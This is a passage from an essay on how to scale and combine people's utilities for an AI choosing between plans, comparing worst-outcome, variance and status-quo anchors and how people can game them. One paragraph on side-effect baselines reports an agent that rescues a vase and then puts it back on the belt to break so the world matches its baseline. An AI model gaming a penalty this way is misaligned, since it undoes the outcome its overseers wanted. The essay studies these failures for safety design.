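| Min-mean | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |
| Mean difference | Yes | No | No |

Suppose we scale Ana's and Ben's utilities over the three plans only. Both have a best plan at 100 and an average of 71.7, so mean-max gives them equal weights and plan C wins. If somebody then lists plan B a second time under a new name, Ana's average falls to 63.75 and Ben's rises to 78.75. The distance from average to best becomes 36.25 for Ana and 21.25 for Ben, so one of her units is worth only 0.59 of his, and plan B wins. Whoever draws up the list can therefore decide the result under mean-max. Under min-max, the duplicate changes nothing, because it cannot be better than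 the best plan or worse than the worst.

To test reversal, suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 90 and 100 to one person and 0, −90 and −100 to another. Their preferences are exactly opposed, so an even-handed sum should be a three-way tie, as it is with min-max. With mean-max, the distance from average to best is 36.7 for the first person and 63.3 for the second, so the first person's preferences count 1.7 times as much. MacAskill and his co-authors reject both mean-max and min-mean on these grounds.

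To illustrate the third property, suppose an AI is about to find out which of two equally likely situations it is in. In one, it will make a yes-or-no decision that only Ana cares about, and in the other, one that only Ben cares about. Each of them gets 1 if the decision goes their way and 0 if it doesn't, so all five methods give them equal weights. Now suppose that in Ana's situation the AI also notices whether the proposal is in blue or black ink. This adds policies such as "yes if the ink is blue, no if it is black", which are halfway between good and bad for Ana. These policies halve the variance of her utilities, from 1/16 to 1/32, so variance normalization raises her weight by about 41%, while her range stays at 1/2. Armstrong considers this a big worry for the variance method, because the world is full of details that make no difference to anyone, and we could never safely leave them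 out.

Min-max passes every test, although Armstrong calls it the dumbest of the methods. He still finds mean-max the most appealing, because he sees an agent's job as moving the world from a random result to the best one, and he sees no clear reason why the worst result should matter. He also suspects that min-max invites extortion. A commenter on the post suggested replacing the random policy with the favourite policy of a randomly chosen theory.

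I give these three properties less weight than the table suggests. Duplicates and irrelevant distinctions only add options in the middle, and min-max passes those tests because it depends only on the two ends, which are also the hardest parts of the scale to find. Another commenter noted that nobody can list all of a capable agent's policies in practice, and that an adversary could exploit a method that requires such a list. We can estimate a variance from a random sample, but a sample will probably miss an outcome as rare as Ana's worst.

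### Who gains

This scaling gives the most influence to people whose worst feasible outcome is only a little worse than their best. Suppose Clara's utility is 100 for plan B, her favorite, and 40 for plan A, which she thinks is the worst thing the AI could do. Her range is 60. Ana prefers A to B by the same 60 units, but her range is 1000. Dividing by the range makes Clara's preference count for 1 and Ana's for 0.06, so Clara would outvote sixteen people with Ana's utilities.

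A commenter under Armstrong's post made this objection to min-max, describing it as "giving overwhelming weight to theories that happen to not care about anything bad happening". The commenter suggested making an extra dollar worth the same to every theory or, in case a theory has no use for money, doing the same with a small share of everything one owns. Someone replied that the value of a dollar reflects only small changes near the present, while min-max covers the whole range. The first commenter answered that most real decisions are about small changes.

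The commenter admitted that the dollar method has a fault of its own. If a theory's utility is the logarithm of the money spent on it, an extra dollar adds more utility when less has been spent. To bring that dollar's value back down to the standard amount, we have to scale down the theory's utility, so we spend even less on it, and in the limit nothing. The commenter still thought the method reasonable for an AI learning people's values, but not for weighing moral theories.

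MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord object to range normalization with the case of Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. The absolutist theory sorts nearly all options into permissible and impermissible, so on that theory lying takes her from the top of the range to the bottom. On the utilitarian theory, saving her family makes a difference of only a handful of lives out of twenty billion. Under range normalization, Sophie should therefore not lie, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%.

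This objection depends on a broad scale. If we draw up the scale for Sophie's decision alone, each theory gives one option a 1 and the other a 0, and the theory with 99% credence determines the choice. A worst-outcome scale therefore either gives the absolutist far too much influence, if it is broad, or risks cyclic choices, if it is drawn up separately for each decision.

The best defence of the scale is that Ana still has as much influence as anyone else. Each person gets one unit to spread over the distance from their worst outcome to their best, and most of Ana's goes to avoiding her worst outcome. If the AI had to choose between Ana's worst and Ben's worst, her preference would count for 0.9 and his for 0.08, so she would be safe in the case that matters most to her. I think this is a good defence if such choices come up. But if nobody ever proposes her worst outcome, most of Ana's influence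 goes unused, while all of Clara's affects the choice between the plans.

This suggests that how much an outcome affects the scale should depend on its probability. It does in variance normalization, which MacAskill and his co-authors favour, but the result depends heavily on which probabilities we use. If we give the seven outcomes in Ana and Ben's table equal probability, one of Ana's units is worth 0.12 of Ben's, the same as on the worst-outcome scale, and plan B wins again. If Ana's worst outcome has a probability of one in a thousand and the other six share the rest equally, one of her units is worth 0.90 of his and plan C wins. MacAskill and his co-authors would use the probabilities a person starts with, before any evidence, because otherwise the scale would shift as the person learned more. It is hard to say what those probabilities would be for an AI choosing on behalf of two people.

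Their theoretical argument also supports variance less clearly than the Sophie example does. They measure a theory's influence by how far its values lie from those of a theory that is indifferent between all options. Equal influence means equal variance if distance is measured in the ordinary straight-line way, but equal range if it is measured by the largest single difference. They concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice, so their case for variance rests mostly on examples like Sophie's.

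One purpose of normalizing is to stop the "utility monster" that MacAskill and his co-authors mention, a person whose preferences are so strong that they would dominate any unscaled sum. Some people would therefore defend Ana's low weight as deliberate, but her long range does not show that she is such a person.

### Understating the worst

Ana can get around this by lying about her worst outcome. If she puts it at −20 instead of −900, her stated range is 120, the same as Ben's. Plan C then wins with a normalized sum of 1.58, against 1.5 for each of the others. To get plan A, she has to claim that nothing the AI could do is worth less than 15 to her, so she must also lie about how much she values Ben's worst outcome and the failure of the talks.

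Ben can do the same. If Ana claims that nothing is worse than plan B and Ben claims that nothing is worse than plan A, both ranges are 60 and plan C wins. The efficient outcomes alone give the same ranges, so in this example the disasters don't affect the scale when both people lie about them as much as they can.

People can also exaggerate their scores for options between the anchors. Suppose Ana and Ben each lower plan C to 0 to help their own favourite. Plans A and B then tie at 1, and if the AI tosses a coin, each person can expect 70, whereas honest reports about the three plans would have given each of them 75. If they both raise C to 1 instead, it wins with a score of 2. When everyone moves their scores to 0 or 1 like this, the normalized sum becomes approval voting, where voters accept or reject each option and the most accepted one wins. The compromise then wins only if enough people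 accept it. Lying about plan C changes only that plan's score, though, while lying about the worst outcome changes how much the person counts in every comparison.

Variance normalization penalizes some exaggeration, because pushing outcomes towards the extremes increases a person's variance and so reduces their weight. Armstrong reports that Cotton-Barratt showed the method can resist lying when the liar does not know what the others want. Ana knows what Ben wants, and her lie works under this method too. If all seven outcomes are equally probable, changing −900 to −20 raises the value of one of her units from 0.12 to 1.03 of Ben's units, and plan C replaces plan B.

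Lying does not always lead to a bad result for the group. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel studies people who are dividing up goods and may report any utility function that rises with the amount they get and never rises faster as they get more. The sum of the normalized reports then decides the division. Sobel compares this with a market in which everyone has the same income and trades according to their true preferences at prices that clear the market. Any division that a constrained version of this market could produce is also an equilibrium of the reporting game, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own report. Under some further conditions, these are the only equilibria in which people do not randomize their reports. The result is reassuring for dividing goods, but the worst outcome for each person in Sobel's model is to get nothing,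 so nobody can gain by playing down a catastrophe.

Ana's lie is also hard to catch. We could check what she says about plans A and C by offering her choices between them, but nobody can ethically offer her a real gamble on her worst outcome. She might be deterred by knowing that the AI will act on what she says. If it believes the −20, it will conclude that a gamble with equal chances of plan A and her worst outcome is as good for her as plan B. In fact, she would refuse any such gamble with more than a 6% chance of her worst outcome. But this risk won't deter her if every available plan is certain and harmless.

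## What a powerful AI does to a worst-outcome scale

So far, the AI has had the same seven outcomes to choose from. A more capable AI could cause others, such as somebody being kept alive and in pain for centuries. A worst-outcome scale includes these outcomes as soon as they are feasible, even if nobody would ever choose them. Armstrong's version of the scale in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* puts zero at the lowest expected utility of any policy. This helps only while the AI can't reliably cause a disaster. Ana's zero was at −36 when the worst policy had a 10% chance of leading to her worst outcome, but a powerful AI could make that outcome nearly certain.

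### How ordinary outcomes crowd together

Suppose a person's worst feasible outcome is at −M and their best is at b. The normalized utility of an outcome worth u is then

v = (u + M)/(b + M) = 1 − (b − u)/(b + M)

As M grows, b − u stays the same, so v approaches 1 for every ordinary outcome. If the AI could do something to Ana that was worth −90,000 to her, plan B would be at 0.9993. Even failed talks would be at 0.999, so everything she is likely to face would fall in the top thousandth of her scale.

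Being close to 1 does her no harm in itself, since adding a constant to someone's utilities never changes which outcome has the highest sum. The harm comes from the shrinking gaps between outcomes, because they shrink more for some people than for others. If Ana is person 1 and Ben is person 2, one of her units is worth

r = (b₂ + M₂)/(b₁ + M₁)

of his. Once both M's are much larger than the b's, r is close to M₂/M₁. Suppose new powers make both worst outcomes a hundred times as bad, at −90,000 for Ana and −2,000 for Ben. Then r falls from 0.12 to 0.023, which is almost exactly the ratio of the M's. How much each person likes their best outcome has almost stopped mattering.

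Now suppose the AI learns to do something to Ben that lowers his worst outcome to −1,900, while Ana's stays at −900.

| Plan | Ana's fraction | Ben's fraction | Sum | Product of gains | Smaller fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.97 | **1.97** | **1,940,000** | 0.97 |
| B | 0.94 | 1 | 1.94 | 1,880,000 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.975 | 0.9875 | 1.9625 | 1,925,625 | **0.975** |

Ben's range is now 2,000, so r is 2 and plan A has the highest normalized sum instead of plan B. As his worst outcome fell, the top plan changed from B to C at −614 and from C to A at −1,300. Neither of them has changed their mind about any plan. Ben has lost both his favourite plan and the compromise because the AI has a new way of hurting him, even though nobody has threatened to use it.

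The Nash rule also switches to A. If u is small compared with M,

ln(u + M) ≈ ln M + u/M

so the logarithm of the product is roughly a constant plus u₁/M₁ + u₂/M₂. This is a weighted sum with nearly the same weights as the normalized sum. The Nash rule also loses most of its usual protection for people who have gained little. With zero at the status quo, Ana's marginal weight falls from 1/15 at plan C to 1/40 at plan A. With zero at −900, it falls only from 1/975 to 1/1,000.

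For now, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects plan C. It measures each person's shortfall as a share of their range and selects the plan whose largest share is smallest. Under plan A the largest share is still Ben's, at 3%, while under plan C it is Ana's, at 2.5%. Once Ben's worst outcome falls below −2,300, his share under plan A drops below 2.5%, and this rule also switches to plan A.

People who don't especially dread anything the AI could do gain the most influence. When Ana's worst outcome was at −900, Clara, who thinks plan A is the worst thing possible, could outvote sixteen people with Ana's utilities. With Ana's worst outcome at −90,000, she could outvote about 1,500. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* calls preferences like Ana's "Top-Heavy", with most options near the top and a few far below. Clara's are close to what it calls "Bipolar",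 with the options in two clusters. A more capable AI makes most people's preferences more Top-Heavy. This would do little harm if everyone's range grew by the same factor, but there is no reason to expect that. Someone who cares about the fate of strangers can lose far more to a powerful AI than someone who cares only about their own comfort, so the altruist's everyday wishes count for less.

### Whose capability?

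Armstrong uses the worst-outcome scale again in *Synthesising divergent preferences* (2019), this time to combine one person's conflicting views about population ethics. One of these views is total utilitarianism, which favours the largest total of wellbeing. He says that no scale, including this one, has particularly nice properties. A commenter asked whether the best and worst policies were those a human could realistically carry out or those available to an agent with unlimited abilities.

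Armstrong at first thought that assuming either human or unlimited abilities would work. The commenter pointed out that a utilitarian with unlimited abilities could take over the universe and fill it with pleasure, while an opponent could fill it with suffering. A human might instead get an equal share of the universe, one part in eight billion, and the range between the best and worst outcomes would be eight billion times shorter. For a value with sharply diminishing returns, unlimited abilities might lengthen the range by a factor of only 2 or 100. Assuming unlimited rather than human abilities would therefore cut the weight of total utilitarianism, relative to that other value, by a factor of between 80 million and 4 billion.

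Armstrong withdrew his answer and said the range should run from the worst to the best that the person themselves could do. The commenter replied that an AI would then obtain different values from two people who differed only in capability. Armstrong answered that the range is supposed to include the full impact of the person switching from opposing a value to maximising it, which is huge for someone about to program an AI.

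This explains why the range depends on power, but not why the weight should. If we measured each person's range by their own abilities, a prisoner would typically get more weight than a president with the same values. This problem doesn't arise for Ana and Ben, because both their ranges cover what the same AI could do, but their relative weights still change whenever the AI learns something new.

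The weights therefore also depend on when we calculate them. Armstrong would calculate them once and never again. The commenter thought we would almost certainly regret this, and that something must be wrong with the idea. Armstrong replied that any method based on differences in future expected value has the same feature. Suppose a value can be 0 or 1 depending on what happens today, and can change by at most 10⁻¹⁰ after that. If we wait two days to normalize it, its range will be ten billion times smaller and its weight ten billion times larger. Armstrong notes that using some idealized moment in the past would still mean choosing a moment.

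People can also fight over when to fix the scale. If the AI is about to become able to cause Ben's −1,900 outcome, Ben should want the scale fixed today, and Ana should want to wait.

### How small a chance would Ana accept?

To find Ana's M, we have to ask her about a gamble. She could have plan B for certain, or she could have plan A with a small chance p of her worst outcome instead. She is indifferent when 100(1 − p) − Mp = 40, which gives

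p = 60/(100 + M)

At M = 900, this is 6%. At M = 90,000, it is about 0.07%, or seven chances in 10,000.

Ana's weight in the normalized sum is 1/(100 + M), which equals p/60, so it is proportional to her answer. Ben's weight is q/60, where q is the chance of his own worst outcome that he would accept to move from plan A to plan B. The number that decides between the plans is then simply

r = p/q

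Suppose Ana and Ben would each accept six chances in 10,000. Then r is 1 and plan C has the highest sum. If Ana says four in 10,000, r is 0.67 and plan B has the highest sum. If she says nine, r is 1.5 and plan A does. She would have to tell these chances apart reliably for something she has never experienced.

Health economists ask milder versions of this question. For *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index*, researchers asked patients to imagine a treatment that would either restore them to full health or kill them, and to give the highest risk of death they would accept. The patients chose from a menu with steps of five percentage points. On that menu, Ana's 6% would become 5%, and her 0.07% would become zero, which implies an infinite range and no weight. The questionnaire also made death less vivid by calling it "failure", as is common in this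 kind of research.

Other surveys use time instead of risk. In *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, people who thought a health state was worse than being dead had to choose between dying immediately and living in that state for 10 − x years, followed by x years in full health. The researchers varied x until the two options seemed equally good, then valued the state at −x/(10 − x), on a scale where being dead is 0 and full health is 1. They used steps of three months, so the lowest possible value was −9.75/0.25 = −39. With steps of one month, it would have been −119. The bottom of the scale therefore came from the design of the questionnaire, not from how bad the worst states are.

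Later designs offered people more healthy years to trade. According to *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, this made the answers depend heavily on how researchers framed the question, and people found the task so difficult that the results were inconsistent. It is also unclear how well people distinguish degrees of awfulness, since several studies found that the average negative value hardly changed with severity. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022) argue in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation* that this could be a selection effect. People differ in how severe a state must be before they consider it worse than death. As severity rises, more people cross that threshold, and their first negative values are close to zero. This pulls the average up even if each person gives lower values to more severe states.

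People do take some account of the size of a risk. *Valuing a Reduction in the Risk of Chronic Kidney Disease* excluded respondents who failed a probability test or rushed through the survey. Among the rest, more people were willing to pay a given price for a larger reduction in risk than for a smaller one. Their answers moved in the right direction, but Ana's answer would also have to be in the right proportion, and for a much stranger outcome. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* put its questions about personal risk in a medical setting because abstract hypothetical questions make people less engaged. It is hard to see how questions about the worst thing an AI could do would avoid being abstract.

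### Whether bliss could balance the horrors

A powerful AI could also create outcomes much better than plan A, which would raise the upper anchors. So whether horrors dominate the scale depends partly on whether the best experiences can be as good as the worst are bad.

In humans and other animals, the best experiences apparently can't match the worst. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, observes that most of us would not accept minutes of torture in return for an equal number of minutes of any emotional high. He cites Carl Shulman's evolutionary explanation. An animal can lose all its future chances of reproducing in a single event, but the best single event brings only some chance of starting one pregnancy, or a gain in status that may help attract mates later. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused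 ethics* describes how critics turn this explanation into an objection. If evolution made our intuitions overly negative, perhaps we shouldn't trust our intuition that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.

Tomasik thinks pleasure and pain could be more symmetric in other kinds of minds. Pain makes an animal avoid something and pleasure makes it seek something, and much of the machinery looks the same with the sign reversed. Stress hormones and other bodily reactions don't have such clear opposites, but they may not be what makes suffering bad. He also imagines a simple learning agent with rewards between 0 and 1. If neutral experience is at 0.5, a pleasure of 0.2 can offset a pain of 0.2, but if neutral is at 1, nearly everything the agent experiences is suffering. So even the claim that pleasure and pain are symmetric depends on where we put zero.

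Symmetry would not solve Ana's problem, though. If the AI could give her something worth +90,000 as well as something worth −90,000, plans A and B would be at 0.5006 and 0.5002, close together in the middle of the scale instead of at the top. Her range would roughly double, so her weight would fall by about half. Her ordinary wishes would still count for almost nothing, now because of both extremes. Redesigning minds also does not help the people whose preferences the AI has to combine today.

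A worst-outcome scale has another problem if, as Tomasik believes, some suffering is too bad for anything to compensate for it. He notes that someone in extreme agony would give up all future pleasure to make it stop, but that people who are calm, including those who have suffered badly before, tend to forget how bad it was. Ana may accept a 6% chance of her worst outcome now and wish during it that she had accepted none. If we go by that later wish, p is zero, M is infinite and she has no weight. No ordinary utility number can represent a preference like that, and a scale that tries to accommodate it gives no weight to the people who dread suffering most.

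### Repairs to the worst-outcome anchor

We could fix a list of outcomes and ignore new ones when we calculate the ranges. If the list has only the original seven, plan B still wins after the AI learns to bring about Ben's −1,900 outcome. But someone has to draw up the list and choose its date, which brings back the dispute over timing. Including every conceivable outcome would avoid choosing a date, but the range would then contain the worst conceivable outcomes from the start.

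Fixing the list also removes the limit on normalized utilities. Ben's new outcome would be at −15.7 on the old scale, so avoiding it would count for much more than anything between his original worst and his best. That is what we want if the danger is real, but it also gives Ben an opportunity to invent dangers. A commenter under *Synthesising divergent preferences* imagines a thousand weak preferences that should all be bounded, except that a glitch in one definition allows an unforeseen maximum of a million. An AI that adds them up is only as friendly as the least friendly preference. A worst-outcome scale limits the damage from such errors because it keeps everyone's normalized utility between 0 and 1.

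Another repair is to leave improbable, very bad outcomes out of the range, for example by ignoring any with less than a 1% chance. If Ana's −900 outcome falls just below that cut-off and all the others stay in, her zero point rises from −900 to 0, r is 1.2 and plan C wins. Plan B wins if the chance is just above 1%, so a negligible change in a forecast can change the plan. The forecast is also circular, because the chance of a very bad outcome depends on what the AI decides, which depends on the scale, which now depends on that chance.

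*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* describes the worst-outcome range as the amount of utility you would give up to take control of a decision away from your nemesis. That amount rises with the power your nemesis would have. Setting zero at a percentile instead requires no forecast. A commenter on the paper suggested using the 10th percentile of all possible actions when combining ten hypotheses about what is valuable. Each hypothesis could then rate up to a tenth of the actions as extremely bad, which amounts to a limited veto. The commenter also considered using the 5th and 95th percentiles, but feared that this might turn into a fight over who could name the most extreme numbers at the fringes.

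With a million people instead of ten hypotheses, the same reasoning would allow each person to veto only a millionth of the actions, and zero would move back almost to the worst outcome. Percentiles also depend on how we list the plans. Suppose we list each of the three plans three times under slightly different names. Ana's worst outcome then makes up one thirteenth of the list instead of one seventh, so it falls below the 10th percentile. Her zero rises to 0 and Ben's to −10, and plan C replaces plan B. Whoever writes the list could therefore influence the result, as with the scales that failed Armstrong's duplication test.

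Using an average as the lower anchor would take every outcome into account, but it can weight preferences very unequally. *Toy model piece 2* gives an example with 101 possible worlds, with 0 to 100 people smiling. One preference is for more smiles, and the other is only against smiles beyond the 94th. The distance from the average world to the best is 100 for the first preference and about 0.42 for the second. After rescaling, the second preference counts about 240 times as much against a 96th smile as the first counts for it.

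We could also choose an ordinary bad outcome as everyone's zero. Suppose losing a year's pay is worth 0 to Ana and −100 to Ben, while a month in hospital is worth −100 to her and 0 to him. Plan A wins if we use the lost pay, which makes r 2, and plan B wins if we use the month in hospital, which makes r 0.5. Both choices are reasonable, and each favours the person who minds that misfortune less.

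Health economists already use an ordinary reference point when they put zero at being dead. In the Canadian survey, one person who answered −39 could bring the average of a group of forty down to zero, even if the other thirty-nine rated the state as good as full health. The researchers therefore replaced each negative value v with v/(1 − v), which turns −39 into −0.975 and −9 into −0.9. They said this was for consistency with most previous studies. *Population preference values for health states*, a British study of leukaemia, raised every value below −1 to −1. Both methods prevent extreme answers from dominating, but they discard most of what people said about how much worse one terrible state is than another.

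The commenter under *Intertheoretic utility comparison* wanted to make a dollar worth the same to everyone so that very remote possibilities wouldn't determine our behaviour. This works, but it makes people's weight depend on their wealth. Suppose Ana has $10,000, Ben has $100,000, and each values an extra dollar in inverse proportion to their wealth. A dollar then adds ten times as much to Ana's utility, so equalizing its value gives each of Ben's units ten times the weight. Someone with no use for money would get even more weight. The commenter was not very worried about theories like that, since we probably wouldn't have to give them any resources, but a person who doesn't care about money may care a great deal about plans A and B. Using a broader basket of resources reduces this problem, though someone still has to decide what goes into it.

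To avoid rewarding wealth, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, scale utilities so that an extra dollar at the poverty line is worth the same to everyone, whatever each person actually has. They reject a simpler scale that runs from the worst outcome to the poverty line. Suppose one person's utility rises in proportion to their consumption and another's rises with its square root, and both utilities are 0 at no consumption and 1 at the poverty line. Near the line, an extra dollar adds half as much to the second person's utility. An AI would then give the dollar to the first person even if they were just above the line and the second was just below it. Under Fleurbaey and Zuber's scale, people below the line always have priority over people above it, provided everyone is averse to risk. An AI using it would bring everyone above the line if there were enough to do so, and otherwise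 would give nobody more than the poverty level.

Somebody still has to set the poverty line, and Fleurbaey and Zuber treat everything people receive as a single good called consumption. Their scale doesn't depend on how bad the worst outcome is, so a terrible worst outcome cannot reduce Ana's influence over everyday choices, but it can give her too much influence over risky ones. If her worst outcome is at −90,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it lowers the expected utility of plan A by about 90 units, which is more than the difference between plans A and B. With an ordinary reference point, Ana can therefore gain by exaggerating her fears whenever a plan she dislikes carries some risk, whereas on a worst-outcome scale she gains by playing them down.

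The commenter who proposed the dollar method also suggested postponing most of the problem. Each theory could get half of the resources for now, and the rest of the bargaining could wait until we better understand how to combine values. In the meantime, Ana and Ben would keep the status quo. It is worth 60 to Ana and only 20 to Ben, so she can wait more easily.

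## Zero at the current state of affairs

With zero at the status quo, a person's normalized utility is the share of their possible improvement that an outcome gives them. For example, Plan C gives Ana 0.375 of her possible improvement.

This zero is attractive because people know their own present. Nobody has to ask Ana what chance of a horrific outcome she would accept, and the AI can check what she says about the status quo by offering her gambles between ordinary outcomes. New ways of hurting her don't move her zero. As with the poverty-line scale, horrors affect a plan's value only when the plan carries a risk of them. Her −900 outcome is at −24 on this scale, so a 1% chance of it lowers the value of plan A from 1 to 0.75.

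The AI can also use this zero as a floor. No plan may then give anyone a negative value, so nobody ends up worse off than they are now.

### The weight of people who are already satisfied

Under the normalized sum, a person's weight is one divided by their range, so it grows without limit as the status quo approaches their best outcome. If Ana's status quo were worth 99 to her, her range would be 1, and one of her units would count as much as 80 of Ben's. Moving her from 99 to 97 would lower the sum by 2, while moving Ben from his status quo to his best outcome would raise it by only 1. On a worst-outcome scale, one person's loss can't lower the sum by more than 1.

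The formula is undefined for somebody who already has their best outcome, because it divides by zero. We could give this person no weight, as Peitler and Schlag do for people who are indifferent among all the outcomes, but this person isn't indifferent and may have a great deal to lose. The alternative is to let them veto any change that makes them worse off. The Nash rule can't rank the outcomes that the floor allows either, because each one gives this person a gain of 0, which makes every product 0.

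People who are badly off have the opposite problem. Suppose Ben falls ill and his status quo drops from 20 to −300. His range grows from 80 to 400, so one of Ana's units now counts for 10 of his instead of 2. The normalized sum already favoured plan A. The Nash rule switches from C to A once Ben's status quo falls below 19, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does so below 4. All three rules therefore now choose A, which Ben likes least of the three plans. The floor doesn't help him much, since it only stops the AI from pushing him below −300.

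Bargaining theory offers one defence of setting zero at the status quo. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes parties who fail to agree as falling back on "the status quo or default option". Someone who is comfortable with the status quo can then hold out for better terms, though holding out doesn't matter if the AI will act without anyone's consent.

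Another defence is that it takes little to please people who are already satisfied. Ana's status quo is at 99, so she needs only one more unit to have everything she wants. This is reasonable for her gains, but most of her influence would come from what she could lose, so almost any reform that helped Ben at her expense would fail.

### "Max minus actual"

A commenter under *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the same one who wanted to equalize the value of a dollar, made a related proposal and later found a mistake in it. The idea was to measure each person's range down from their best outcome to what they actually get:

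wᵢ = 1/(bᵢ − uᵢ(x))

Here x is the outcome the group ends up choosing, so the definition is circular. The weights depend on the outcome they determine. The commenter therefore looked for an outcome that has the largest weighted sum under the weights it produces, and sketched a proof that one always exists if lotteries are available.

The commenter also tried to prove that only one profile of utilities could pass this test. If two different profiles passed, the people whose weights were higher in one of them would, on balance, also have to do better there. The commenter thought this was impossible, mistakenly believing that a person's weight falls as they do better. It rises, because doing better shortens the distance to the person's best outcome. The commenter added a correction admitting the sign error, which invalidated both the proof of uniqueness and the original reason for finding the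 proposal fair.

The example of Ana and Ben shows how badly uniqueness can fail. Under plan C, both are 25 units short of their best, so their weights are equal and C has the highest sum. Under plan A, Ana is not short at all, so her weight is infinite and A wins. Plan B wins under its own weights for the same reason, with Ben in Ana's place. All three plans pass the test, so it can't decide between them. Another commenter in the thread objected that if an outcome is ideal for everyone, there is no distance to normalize, and that a good method shouldn't rule such outcomes out.

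The commenter noted that measuring from a default up to the actual outcome would have the right sign, as in the Nash rule, but found this less appealing. This measure does make a person's weight fall as they gain. If the status quo is the default and lotteries are allowed, exactly one outcome passes, a lottery with about a 49% chance of plan A and a 51% chance of plan C. A fixed status quo scale has the fault the commenter found, since it gives people more weight the better off they already are.

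### Which best outcome?

When zero is this close to the top of the scale, small changes at the top matter much more. If Ana's best outcome were 25 units worse, her range would shrink by 2.5% on the worst-outcome scale but by 62.5% on the status quo scale.

It therefore matters whether a person's "best" includes outcomes that the floor rules out. A floor at the status quo removes plan B, and if the top of Ben's range is then plan C, the normalized sum narrowly picks C instead of A. If Ana's status quo were worth 61 to her instead of 60, A would win again.

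One person's status quo can now change another person's range. The earlier result that a higher zero never hurts the person who has it assumed fixed upper anchors, so it can fail here. Suppose Ben's status quo is 10 and Ana's is 40. Plan B just meets the floor, so the ranges are 60 for Ana and 90 for Ben, and plan A wins with 1.33 against 1.31 for C. If Ana's status quo rises to 41, the floor removes plan B, Ben's range shrinks to 65, and plan C wins with 1.58 against 1.46 for A. Ana's one-unit improvement lowers her result from 100 to 75.

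Keeping everyone's overall best as the upper anchor avoids this, but then Ben's weight depends on a plan that he can't have.

### Frozen, expected or updated

Researchers who want to stop AI systems from causing unintended damage measure that damage against a baseline, so they also have to decide what "no change" means. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares three baselines, each a different definition of the status quo.

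The first is the frozen present, the state of the world when the AI starts work. It is the easiest to use. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduces a test environment for side effects, points out that it requires no computation but counts every natural change as a side effect, so an AI that avoids side effects has a reason to stop changes it did not cause. *Low impact agency* (2023) calls this the interference problem. If Ana's business was going to fail anyway, a floor at the frozen present would require every plan to make up for the failure, possibly at Ben's expense.

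The second baseline is the expected course of events, meaning what would have happened if the AI had never acted. Finding it requires a simulation, which gives many possible worlds when chance plays a large part. *SafeLife 1.0* handles this by comparing whole distributions of states.

The expected course can also give an AI a reason to undo its own good work. In one of the 2018 experiments, a vase is on a conveyor belt and will break unless the agent takes it off. The agent earns its reward by rescuing the vase, then puts it back on the belt so that the world matches the baseline, in which the vase breaks. A promise that nobody will fall below their expected course also allows an AI to undo its good work. If Ben's expected course stays at 20, the AI could raise him to 75 and later return him to 20 without breaking its promise.

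The third baseline is updated at each step. It compares the result of the AI's current action with what would happen if it did nothing, starting from the world as it was a moment ago. The AI then has no reason to put the vase back. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline because it avoids penalizing one action many times and never penalizes doing nothing.

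But some reversals are good. An AI that opens a gate to let a truck through should close it again before the animals escape. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that the updated baseline removes the incentive for good reversals as well as bad ones. The paper suggests going back to the expected course as the baseline and relying on the task's reward to protect the results the AI is supposed to achieve, such as an unbroken vase.

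If the floor is updated at each step, the AI never leaves the first plan it chooses. If it starts with plan C, both people are at 75, and moving to A or B would put one of them below their new floor. If it starts with A, moving to C would take Ana from 100 to 75. So whoever decides which plan the AI considers first could decide the final result.

An updated baseline can also miss slow damage. Suppose the AI starts something that will hurt Ben in a month and then does nothing. On each later day, Ben is no worse off than if the AI had done nothing that day. The 2018 paper deals with this by simulating the future twice when the AI acts, once with the action and once without it. Both simulations assume that the AI does nothing afterwards. The damage then counts against the action that caused it.

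The second and third baselines assume that doing nothing is acceptable. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) objects that doing nothing isn't always safe. If an AI already runs a power grid, doing nothing means a blackout, and almost any plan would count as an improvement.

### Choosing the date

The date matters even if everyone accepts the same kind of baseline. Suppose that without the AI, Ana's business would slowly fail while Ben recovered from an illness. Their best outcomes stay at 100, and we set zero at the level each of them would have reached by a certain date:

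| Zero set at | Ana's status quo | Ben's status quo | Ben's units per unit of Ana's | Highest normalized sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 20 | 2 | Plan A |
| Six months from now | 40 | 35 | 1.08 | Plan C |
| A year from now | 20 | 50 | 0.63 | Plan B |

Each date favours the person who would be doing better at that time, so Ana should argue for today and Ben for next year.

People can also change their position before the date arrives. If zero is at the frozen present, Ben could borrow money and live well on the day the AI measures his utility. Raising his status quo from 20 to 50 would change the winner from plan A to plan C. Borrowing would work less well if zero were at his expected course, because the forecast would include the repayments. But Ana could change the forecast by signing a long contract that kept her at 60 for the whole year. With zero a year from now, plan C would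 then replace plan B as the winner.

Neither trick requires anyone to lie, but both have drawbacks. Borrowing and long contracts may leave people worse off if the AI never chooses a plan. Ana and Ben can also affect each other's position, and if one can make the fallback worse for the other, threats become a separate problem.

### Better for everyone than no AI

David Dalrymple (davidad), who has been a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, proposes using as a floor the way things would be expected to go without a powerful AI. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he argues that world-changing uses of AI should come as close as possible to being fair Pareto improvements for all citizens. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. He would use the Nash rule to find one, with a fallback in which a randomly chosen person decides.

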